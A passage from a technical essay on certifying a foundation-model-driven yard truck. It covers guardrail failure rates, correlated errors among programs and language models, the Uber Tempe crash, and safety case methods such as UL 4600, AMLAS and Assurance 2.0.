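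| 1 in 100 | 0.0101 | 1.0×10⁻⁵ | 99,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1001 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |

If a shared cause makes the guardrail miss 1% of the model's errors, improving the guardrail in all other cases barely lowers the truck's failure rate. Cutting its misses in those cases from one in ten thousand to one in a million would lower the rate by only 1%.

By the 3/n rule, showing directly that *m* is below 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 unsafe proposals, all of which the guardrail must catch. At one unsafe proposal per thousand hours, the model would need 30 million hours to produce them, the same time it would take to test the whole truck directly. The guardrail therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers can establish *m* another way, such as by staging scenes or analysing the physics of the lidar.

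Butler and Finelli made the same point about redundant software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at very high reliability, and that the subjective arguments for this assumption are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

A more modest check is feasible. To rule out a shared cause behind 1% or more of unsafe proposals, the builder needs about 300 real examples. A hundred trucks running day and night with safety drivers aboard would produce that many in about four months. This check could reveal that the truck misses its target by a factor of a hundred, but it would not prove that the truck meets it.

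The calculation so far also relies on the model rarely making unsafe proposals. The D + QM split doesn't allow the safety argument to rely on this. If a person is in the truck's way once an hour and the builder assumes the model drives at them every time, *m* must be below 10⁻⁷, a limit a thousand times stricter than before.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers once hoped to get reliable software by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In the classic test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write a program from one specification without discussing it with each other. The program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version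 had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked extensively.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such tests.

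About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Programs from both universities failed together, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

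The programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and were all written for one problem. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to others. Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only one aspect of the technique, the assumption of statistical independence.

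Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate teams might fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. If two teams work independently, the chance that both versions fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

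The two versions therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of yard scenes are hard, each version independently fails in a tenth of those, and neither fails elsewhere. Each version then fails in one scene in 1,000 overall. If their failures were independent across all scenes, both would fail in one scene in a million, but they actually fail together in one in 10,000.

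A guardrail isn't a second version of the model, however. It does a simpler job with a different sensor, so its hard scenes may be different ones. With separate difficulty functions for the model and the guardrail, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance can even be negative. Low sun dazzles a camera but has less effect on lidar, and dark clothing reflects little laser light but may be easy to see in a camera image. Fog impairs both sensors. The builder has to find and control the conditions that impair both, because they contribute most of the positive covariance.

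Testing can make the remaining failures of the model and the guardrail more likely to coincide. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off that arises when debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but also makes the versions more alike. If the truck's engineers use the same list of yard scenes to improve both the model and the guardrail, the remaining failures will tend to be in scenes missing from the list, where neither has been corrected.

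### Errors that large models share

One alternative to a simple guardrail is a second foundation model that checks the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

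Voting among models doesn't reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

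Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what a builder would gain by taking the checker from another model family. They had 15 open models judge the same claims and counted how often two accepted the same false one. If the models' error rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, that happens with probability

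pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

When the models' judgements were read from their internal activations with one common method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Disagreement between two models exposed only about two-fifths of the better model's mistakes.

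Gorbett and colleagues conclude that correlation accounts for about half of the shared errors, so accuracy matters at least as much as diversity. That conclusion doesn't carry over to the truck, because their models were wrong far more often than a safety component is allowed to be. Suppose the model errs in one encounter in 1,000 and the guardrail in one in 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.03 between their errors, they would fail together about 96 times as often as they would if the errors were independent. When errors are this rare, even a weak correlation can account for nearly all the remaining risk.

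Adding a third component makes the analysis harder. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed together on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. For example, three components could each fail half the time and be independent in every pair, but all three might fail together a quarter of the time or never. A builder who adds a monitor to the model and guardrail therefore can't justify the combination by testing the components two at a time.

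All of these measurements come from models answering the same text questions. They are good evidence against relying on a second large model as a guardrail, but we can infer little from them about how often a camera-based model and a lidar rule would miss the same worker. No published study has measured that for a yard.

### Four places the uncertainty can go

Missing an obstacle isn't the only way a guardrail can fail, and stopping the truck isn't always harmless. A fuller version of the hazard rate is

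h = u × (a + b + c) + s × k.

*a*, *b* and *c* are the probabilities that the guardrail fails in the first, second and third ways in the table, *s* is the number of needless stops per hour, and *k* is the probability that a needless stop hurts someone.

| Term | What goes wrong | Example on the truck | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | The guardrail doesn't detect the danger | Fog weakens the lidar's returns from a worker | Measured detection of dummies in each type of weather |
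| *b* | It detects the object, but its rule allows the path | The rule assumes that people walk, and a worker runs | Records of how people move in the yard |
| *c* | It rejects the path, but the fallback cannot reach a safe state | The truck stops on a level crossing | A check of every part of the route |
| *s* × *k* | It stops the truck when nothing is wrong | A car hits the truck from behind | Needless stops per hour, and the traffic behind |

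Bansal and colleagues' safety proof for their guardrail takes most of these terms as assumptions. It assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that a safe action is always available, and that the software stays within its stated limits. Such a proof is valuable because it identifies what the assessor still has to investigate.

Of the four terms, *a* benefits most from a guardrail. Engineers can measure how many laser points come back from a crouching worker at ten metres. The result still holds when the supplier retrains the model, as long as the lidar and its software stay the same.

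For the road truck, *c* may be the hardest to reduce. If one rejected path in a hundred occurs where stopping is dangerous, and a tenth of those stops lead to a collision, then *c* is 10⁻³. That is ten times the miss rate allowed for the whole guardrail, so the guardrail would exceed that limit even with perfect detection and perfect rules. The closed site has few such places, and the company could avoid them by changing the route.

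### Commands whose safety depends on the machine

A rule can also fail because the guardrail lacks the information needed to decide the case. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman studied this in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026), using typed commands to industrial controllers, the computers that run factory machines. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the light curtain, a protective beam across the machine's opening, is clear, but dangerous when somebody's arm is interrupting the beam. A checker that sees only the words can't distinguish the two cases, so on average it gets one of the two right, however intelligent it is.

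The researchers built 15 such pairs from the rules of three systems and gave credit only when a model answered both halves correctly. They tested four open language models, first with the command alone, then with the safety rules added, and finally with the machine's current readings as well.

| Model | Pairs correct, command only | With rules | With rules and readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
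| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three isolated successes without readings came from random variation between runs. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the problem. Given only the command, one Mistral model refused everything and scored 66% on the full set of 50 cases, while the other allowed everything and scored 34%. Their scores differed only because the set contained more dangerous cases than safe ones.

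The paper's title is half right. Without the machine's readings, the input was the limit, and a better model could not have overcome it. Once every model had the readings, scores still ranged from 0 to 13, so the model was then the limit. A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which shows that the readings were sufficient. This wasn't an independent test, because Taukoor and colleagues used the same rules to define the correct answers.

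The study also tested two commercial-style filters that look for harmful text. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock, a rule that blocks an operation until conditions are safe. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of the 28, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. Neither filter received the machine's readings, so even Granite Guardian's correct warnings were not evidence that it had assessed the situation correctly.

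The test was small and used models that are small by current standards. The readings were always accurate, and nobody ran the commands on a real machine. Stronger models would probably do better with the readings. The method is more useful than the scores because an assessor can apply it to any guardrail by looking for two situations that give the guardrail identical inputs but require opposite answers.

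In several situations, the yard truck's lidar can't distinguish safe conditions from dangerous ones. A pallet with a worker hidden behind it produces the same lidar reading as a pallet with nobody there, so the speed rule has to cover every pallet. Similarly, "pull away from dock 6" is safe once the loading crew has finished but could be fatal while a forklift is inside the trailer, where the lidar can't detect it. A switch on the dock's locking device could signal to the guardrail that loading has finished, and the rule would then be one line of code. The remaining uncertainty would be about the switch and whether staff use the lock properly, both of which engineers already know how to assess.

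### False alarms and the Tempe crash

Needless stops are more than an inconvenience, because even a very low error rate can produce many of them. The truck's guardrail checks 36,000 proposals an hour. If it wrongly rejects one in a million, the truck brakes for nothing about every 28 hours. If one proposal per thousand hours is unsafe, staff would see 36 needless stops for every useful one, and many would conclude that the guardrail was broken.

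On the road, where needless hard braking is an ASIL C hazard, the limit is much stricter. If one needless stop in 1,000 led to an injury, one such stop every 10,000 hours would by itself use up the truck's entire risk allowance. The guardrail could then wrongly reject no more than one proposal in 360 million. A builder who can't meet that limit will want to delay the brakes or make them less sensitive.

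In a similar case, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her by braking within the limits Uber had set.

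The system could still have braked to make the impact less severe, but its design ruled out emergency braking for that purpose alone. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes "action suppression", a feature that delayed planned braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added it to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. An early NTSB report, quoted by the Californian broadcaster KQED, said emergency braking was disabled for a similar reason, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

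The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, braking from about 40 mph at 7 m/s² for the full 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to around 10 mph, or to about 22 mph if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond. Without the extra second, braking for only the last 0.2 seconds would have reduced the speed by about 3 mph.

Two other safeguards were missing. The Volvo's factory-fitted system for avoiding pedestrians might have served as a separate guardrail, but it deactivated by design while Uber's system was under test. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars some months earlier, and the NTSB criticised the company's inadequate safety culture.

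Uber's system was not a foundation model, but its suppression feature clearly shows how pressure to prevent needless stops can weaken a system's ability to make necessary ones. In the hazard formula, lowering *s* raised *b*. False alarms don't explain the whole crash, because the car had first failed to work out what Herzberg was and where she was going. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

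Such a delay would be unsafe in the yard truck. At 20 km/h, the truck needs about 5.1 metres to stop for a stationary worker, and waiting one second would add 5.6 metres. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every condition that delays, limits or disables the guardrail, including any that engineers add after trials begin.

### Would three layers help?

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a single guardrail cannot be enough for an agent built on a language model, because the facts a guardrail needs become available at different times. Before the machine observes the world, a first layer can check whether an instruction comes from an authorised person and follows the rules. When sensor readings arrive, a second layer can check whether conditions are within the operational design domain.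 A third layer can check that the machine keeps a safe distance from people, but only while the machine is moving.

Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract. If its assumptions hold, it meets its guarantee with a stated probability, and the next layer takes that guarantee as its assumption. On the yard truck, the first layer might reject a request to enter a closed bay, the second might keep the truck parked in thick fog, and the third would brake for a worker.

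Assigning each check to the moment when its facts are available is good engineering, and it fits the results from the industrial controllers. The claim that three layers are the necessary minimum is weaker. The proof treats a single component that makes the checks one after another as three hidden layers, and almost any counterexample can be reinterpreted this way. The number of layers should also depend on the hazard, since a brake that stops the truck for any solid object can prevent a collision no matter who sent the instruction.

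The contracts' arithmetic gives less comfort than the guardrail formula. Bensalem and colleagues count the system as safe only if all three guarantees hold, so the layers work like links in a chain. In their invented example of a care robot, the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The lowest possible chance that all three hold is

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

With more favourable assumptions about how the earlier layers help the later ones, the probability that every guarantee holds is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857. Either way, the robot violates at least one guarantee in more than 14% of cases. Small failure probabilities can add up in this structure, rather than multiplying as they would with a backup, and a strong layer doesn't compensate for a weak one.

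One of the formulas is also wrong. The paper adds the chances that each pair of layers fails together to the 0.77 and presents the result as another guaranteed minimum. The result is a maximum, because it leaves out the chance that all three layers fail at once, so an assessor shouldn't accept it as a lower bound. The paper's own figures show the error, since this "minimum" is 0.830 and the exact value for the same inputs is 0.826.

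Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate the probabilities from an agent's behaviour, and that layers using the same language model may fail together. As a partial remedy, they base the last layer on a model of the machine's motion that shares nothing with the language model. This is sensible, but an ordinary guardrail already needs the same separation.

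### A test to apply to each hazard

Asking whether "the guardrail" makes certification easier is too broad, because the answer differs between hazards on the same truck. For each one, the builder and the assessor can work through these questions:

- Can engineers state the danger in quantities the guardrail measures, such as speed or distance? If two situations give identical measurements but need opposite answers, the guardrail must treat both as dangerous or get more information.
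- Does the guardrail obtain those measurements without the model, and have engineers looked for conditions that defeat both?
- Can the fallback reach a safe state from every situation the model could create?
- Can the operation tolerate the needless stops without anyone weakening the guardrail?

A final check is to assume, in the safety argument, that the model proposes a dangerous path at every opportunity. If the argument still holds, the guardrail works well enough that this part of the certification no longer depends on the model. If it fails, some of the safety depends on the model behaving well, and the builder must provide evidence that it does.

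| Hazard | Measurable without the model? | Safe state within reach? | Effect of the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the site's speed limit | Yes, from wheel speed | Yes | Simplifies certification |
| Hitting a visible person on the closed site | Yes, by lidar in suitable weather | Yes, at low speed | Simplifies it within stated limits |
| Hitting a worker hidden behind a pallet | Only by treating every pallet as a danger | Yes, below about 9.5 km/h | Simplifies it, but slows the work |
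| Pulling away while a forklift is in the trailer | Yes, with a switch on the dock lock | Yes, by staying put | Moves the uncertainty to the switch and the staff |
| Entering a bay closed for maintenance | Only with an accurate map | Yes | Moves the uncertainty to whoever updates the map |
| Misreading a police officer's hand signals on the road | No, because the meaning requires learned perception | Not always | Does not simplify it |

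Moving uncertainty can still be worthwhile. The dock switch is ordinary hardware with a measurable failure rate, so the builder replaces a hard problem with a familiar one. But a guardrail for the hand signals would itself need a learned component.

### Replies from both sides

A defender of guardrails could agree that they move uncertainty and say that this is their purpose. Nobody can measure how often a foundation model will misunderstand a yard, but technicians can drape wet plastic over a dummy, measure what the lidar detects, repeat the test in fog and publish the limits. The evidence on shared failures comes mainly from programs and models that do the same task with the same information, whereas a guardrail does an easier task with its own sensor. The defender can also point out that measuring a distance wrong by a few centimetres matters much less than an error in recognising a person,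 because engineers can add a margin to cover the distance error.

A sceptic would reply that driving is difficult because it requires recognising people, predicting what they will do and deciding when to stop. A guardrail that avoids those judgements must treat every object as a person, and people who have to get work done will ask for exceptions. An exception for drifting cardboard requires the guardrail to recognise cardboard. After enough exceptions, the guardrail becomes a second driving system with the same weaknesses as the first, and both may fail together from a shared cause that nobody thought to list.

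The defender has the better argument for the closed site, where a needless stop wastes only time and the company can refuse the exceptions. The sceptic's argument is stronger on public roads. To answer it, a builder would need to show that a guardrail without learned perception can protect people without making needless hard stops so often that it endangers the traffic behind.

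## Writing the safety case

The software rules in IEC 61508 let a maker claim an integrity level by following listed techniques. No agreed list exists for a foundation model, so the maker has to show safety another way, usually with a safety case. The assessor then asks what must be true for the system to be safe, and whether the evidence shows it. The yard truck's maker can combine lidar measurements, brake tests and site rules, as long as it explains why these are enough together.

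Safety cases are older than machine learning. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces them to industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers also turned to them when conventional software spread quickly into safety-related systems, according to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites a NASA report that describes such cases as the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems, but found no explicit mention of them in the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning.

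This freedom makes it easier for an assessor to overlook a missing step, because a free-form argument can't be checked against a list of techniques.

### The parts of an argument

The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement about the system that could be true or false | The truck stops before it reaches a person |
| Evidence | A result or record that supports a claim | Stopping distances measured with a full trailer |
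| Argument | The reason the evidence supports the claim | The lidar detects people from farther away than the longest stopping distance |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true without showing it | Only trained staff enter the yard |
| Defeater | A reason the argument might fail | Nobody tested the brakes on ice |

A defeater can either rebut a claim or undercut the evidence for it. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of the truck failing to stop. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the engineers measured the stopping distances with new tyres, the claim may still be true, but the measurements don't support it for a truck with worn tyres.

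Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram shows how the claim splits into smaller ones, and a circle holds evidence. Context and assumptions go at the side. A small diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the context defines each of those terms. The argument then splits by hazard, with one claim each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

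He also separates the risk argument, which contains only claims about what causes or prevents a hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence. For example, the truck's stopping distance belongs in the risk argument, and the test engineer's qualifications belong in the confidence argument. Mixing the two produces long documents in which readers can hardly find the reason the system is supposed to be safe.

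### UL 4600

Engineers can split the safety argument for a foundation model into parts and check each one, even though they can't do this with the model itself. The main safety case templates split the argument in different ways.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Its lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, said that UL was "standardizing the safety case" and not the product, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The standard divides the case by topic, including risk analysis, testing, data and maintenance. Each clause lists prompts, graded from mandatory to recommended. Makers may skip prompts that don't apply to their vehicle. One prompt concerns detecting black tyre tread on a freshly paved black road.

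The safety case covers more than the vehicle. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third edition, 2023) also includes in its scope any infrastructure, services and support processes that safety relies on. For the yard truck, these would include the gate that keeps visitors out and the technician who cleans the lidar.

Some of the required evidence is easier to collect for the guardrail than for the model. The draft of the standard examined in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) requires a builder who claims that perception works acceptably to report at least how often it misses objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. The builder can measure both rates for the guardrail's lidar, but not for the model, because the model outputs only a path.

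UL 4600 sets neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable risk levels, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains. The case's author has to define "safe" and justify the definition, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out. The standard does highly recommend adding up the risks of the whole item, which ISO 26262 does not do. If the truck had five hazards that each just met the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the total would be 5×10⁻⁷ per hour.

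Under UL 4600, an independent assessor must review the safety case, but the assessor may be an employee of the maker. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, says that the assessor mainly audits completeness and traceability, while experts within the development team assess the technical substance. Conformity is therefore good evidence that the maker considered the right topics, but weaker evidence that its answers are correct. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends combining UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083, which adds risk criteria and validation metrics.

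### AMLAS

Developers using AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, argue separately for each learned component that it meets the safety requirements the system's engineers have given it. The argument covers six lifecycle stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a ready-made GSN pattern for the developers to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the process yields 34 items of evidence.

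Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a stop-sign detector, the same example BSI uses for ISO/PAS 8800. They say in a footnote that they mainly address traditional machine learning, not generative models such as large language models. The truck's builder could complete the stages for scope, verification and deployment, but the supplier did most of the work that the data and training stages cover. In GSN, many of the claims about data and training would therefore keep the diamond that marks them as undeveloped.

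The guardrail may make AMLAS unnecessary for the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) note in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that redundancy from components that aren't learned may reduce the burden on the learned one. If the guardrail is responsible for the whole safety requirement, the model has none for the safety case to address. AMLAS would become useful again if the builder added a small neural network to detect people.

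AMLAS also explicitly assumes that the system's engineers chose the right requirements for the component, and leaves that assumption to be justified in the safety case for the whole system. For example, even a perfect AMLAS case for a detector that works at 15 metres does not show that a truck is safe if the truck needs 20 metres to stop.

A version for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns actions by trial and error, comes closer to what the truck's model does. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) demonstrates it on a delivery vehicle that drives itself to a goal, but leaves for future work how to produce evidence for a physical robot trained in simulation.

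### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, restricts how a safety case argues rather than which topics it covers. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) allows only five kinds of step in an argument: making a vague claim concrete, substituting an equivalent claim, breaking a claim into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. Wherever possible, the steps should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. An assessor can then test each split by asking whether all the smaller claims could be true and the larger one still false.

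Authors must also look for defeaters, or challenges to the safety case, and record how they answer each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three possible responses: defeat the challenge, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt. It also notes that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how much evidence is enough, presumably because that depends on the system.

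Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how to divide a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers outlines for particular topics, including a safety monitor like the truck's guardrail. The 2025 study *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, by researchers at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, divides the whole case into three lifecycle phases (requirements, testing and use after release) with 15 steps in total. Each step has claims about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and for each of these a claim that someone has measured it properly, which makes at least 150 sub-cases.

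The team applied the scheme to Wayve's AV2.0, in which a single neural network does the whole driving task, so engineers cannot verify parts of the network separately. The argument has 150 parts, most of which concern the work done around the network. The published examples cover the requirements documents, the testing staff and the monitoring methods. The evidence that the testers are suitable is their résumés, backed by a report that checks their qualifications and experience.

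This is nearly all confidence argument, in Hawkins's terms. None of the three examples includes a result showing how the vehicle drives, and their tables have no column for defeaters, although defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0. The researchers acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence. An assessor could use their scheme to find a missing document, but not to determine whether the car stops for a pedestrian.

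| Template | How it divides the argument | What the maker must produce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | By topic, across the whole item | An answer to each relevant prompt, and an independent assessment | The acceptable risk |
| AMLAS | By learned component, then lifecycle stage | Evidence from six stages | Whether the component has the right requirements |
| Assurance 2.0 | As the author chooses, using five kinds of step | Defeaters and answers to them | How much evidence is enough |
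| Warwick and Wayve's version | By lifecycle phase, step and factor | At least 150 sub-cases | How to quantify confidence |

### Patterns for a model that takes instructions

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), from York University in Canada and Japan's National Institute of Informatics, adds a branch that none of these templates has, for a passenger who tells the car to do something dangerous. The researchers built a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives from camera images and follows plain-language instructions.

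The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. The stated context limits this claim to the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the only sensor and other road users who behave randomly. Supporting claims include that SimLingo processes camera information properly, rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. The researchers divide the claims about instructions among nine driving situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing.

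They extended the usual automotive hazard analysis to find the dangerous instructions. For each situation, they considered what a dangerous instruction could cause and rated the risk, then added "safe events" that describe what should happen after a safe instruction. This is useful because the same words can be safe or dangerous depending on the scene, as with commands to industrial controllers.

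The evidence is the weakest part. The procedure is to take each lowest-level claim and look for a supporting item in the system's own documentation. It has no step for seeking evidence against the claim, so it is prone to confirmation bias. The reason given for accepting safe instructions is also partly that the simulator gives a car penalty points for refusing them.

The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet covered ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, conflicts between the model's visual and text inputs, or uncertainty. They also plan to make the method better at tracing claims, enable it to adapt as driving situations change, and test it on other models.

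The safety case treats the nine situations separately, but they aren't independent, because the same weights handle all of them. If developers retrained SimLingo to refuse a dangerous U-turn, they would need new evidence for every branch, even though only one claim had failed.

### A short case for the yard truck

The yard truck's builder can avoid much of this difficulty by dividing the argument into the steps that prevent a collision. The invented case below covers the closed site and one hazard, striking a person. A full case would need branches for other hazards, such as pulling away while a forklift is in the trailer.

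The top claim is that the truck strikes a person less than once in ten million hours when operating in permitted weather and at permitted speeds. The argument assumes that every path the model proposes is dangerous, so no sub-claim depends on how well the model drives.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail detects every person in the truck's way, or an object that could hide them, in time to stop | Lidar measurements of dummies standing, crouching and lying down in each permitted kind of weather | Something hides a worker from the lidar without registering as an object |
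| Its rules reject every path on which the truck could hit someone before stopping | Stopping-distance calculations, tests of each rule, and records of how people move in the yard | A worker runs faster than the rules assume |
| After a rejection or a guardrail failure, the truck brakes safely to a standstill | Brake tests with loaded trailers, hardware failure rates and injected faults | One fault disables both the guardrail and the brakes |
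| The model cannot delay, overload or mislead the guardrail | Separate computers and power supplies, and tests with late or malformed paths | Both computers receive updates through the same connection |

An assessor should start with the first defeater, because test results alone can't answer it. Even if the guardrail detected the dummy in all of 3,000 staged scenes, the results would only support a miss rate below about one in 1,000. If someone is in the truck's way once an hour, the target requires a miss rate of one in ten million.

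The sub-claim therefore has to rest on physics. The builder can calculate how many laser points an object of a given size returns at a given distance, and use the staged scenes to check the calculation. But the calculation assumes that surfaces reflect enough light back to the lidar, and a wet plastic sheet that deflects the laser violates that assumption.

The builder could try to defeat the challenge by making the guardrail treat missing returns as an obstacle, but wet asphalt can also return little light, so the truck might keep stopping in the rain. The builder could mitigate the problem by adding radar and banning loose sheeting from the driving lanes. Accepting the problem as a residual doubt would be harder to justify. If a sheet hid someone in the truck's way once every 100,000 hours, the truck could meet its target only if the model avoided at least 99% of those people, and the builder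 would then need evidence that it does.

Doubts about the four sub-claims can also add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each may be only 80% sure that all four hold.

### How cases go wrong

The best-known bad example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his official review. Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's findings that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and amounted to paperwork. Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the case with proper care.

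One cause of such failures is confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to show that the truck is safe will tend to stage scenes that the truck can handle. The pressure to do this grows if the safety work starts after the design is finished, because discovering the problem with the plastic sheet would then mean replacing a lidar that the company has already bought. Hawkins recommends treating each claim as a proposal. After writing each level of the argument, the engineers look for challenges to it before starting the next.

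Unstated assumptions are harder to notice. The truck's case may rely on people in the yard being trained, but overlook the delivery drivers who walk across it to find a toilet. UL 4600 helps by attaching measurements from real operation, called safety performance indicators, to parts of the case. The freight company could count the untrained people who enter the yard each month and review the argument if the number exceeds a limit.

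Even a careful list of hazards can be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had to revisit their hazard analysis during deployment. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, a danger the developers hadn't identified during design.

Evidence can also describe a different model from the one in use. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's small computer needs a compressed version of the detector, with weights stored less precisely, so Paterson and colleagues have the developers repeat the verification on that computer. An assessor can catch many such errors by checking that every test result is labelled with the exact model, software and hardware tested. If the truck's model were retrained, the lidar measurements would still be valid, but the builder would have to repeat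 the tests of late and malformed paths.

### Do safety cases create false confidence?

Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage people to collect support for a conclusion they have already reached. A long, orderly diagram can then make a weak conclusion look well supported. The danger is greater when outsiders see only the diagram. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that the self-driving company Aurora published the structure of its argument without evidence for the claims, because the document was meant for the public. Readers of such a document can see which claims the company believes it must support, but they can't judge whether it has supported them.

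Hawkins accepts the criticisms of current practice but argues that the remedy is a better process, with challenges built in from the start and independent review. The Nimrod findings partly support him, because Haddon-Cave blamed how people had prepared the safety case, not the idea of having one. But Hawkins illustrates his method on a simplified insulin pump, which doesn't show that the method makes systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins acknowledge that proponents have justified safety cases with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments.

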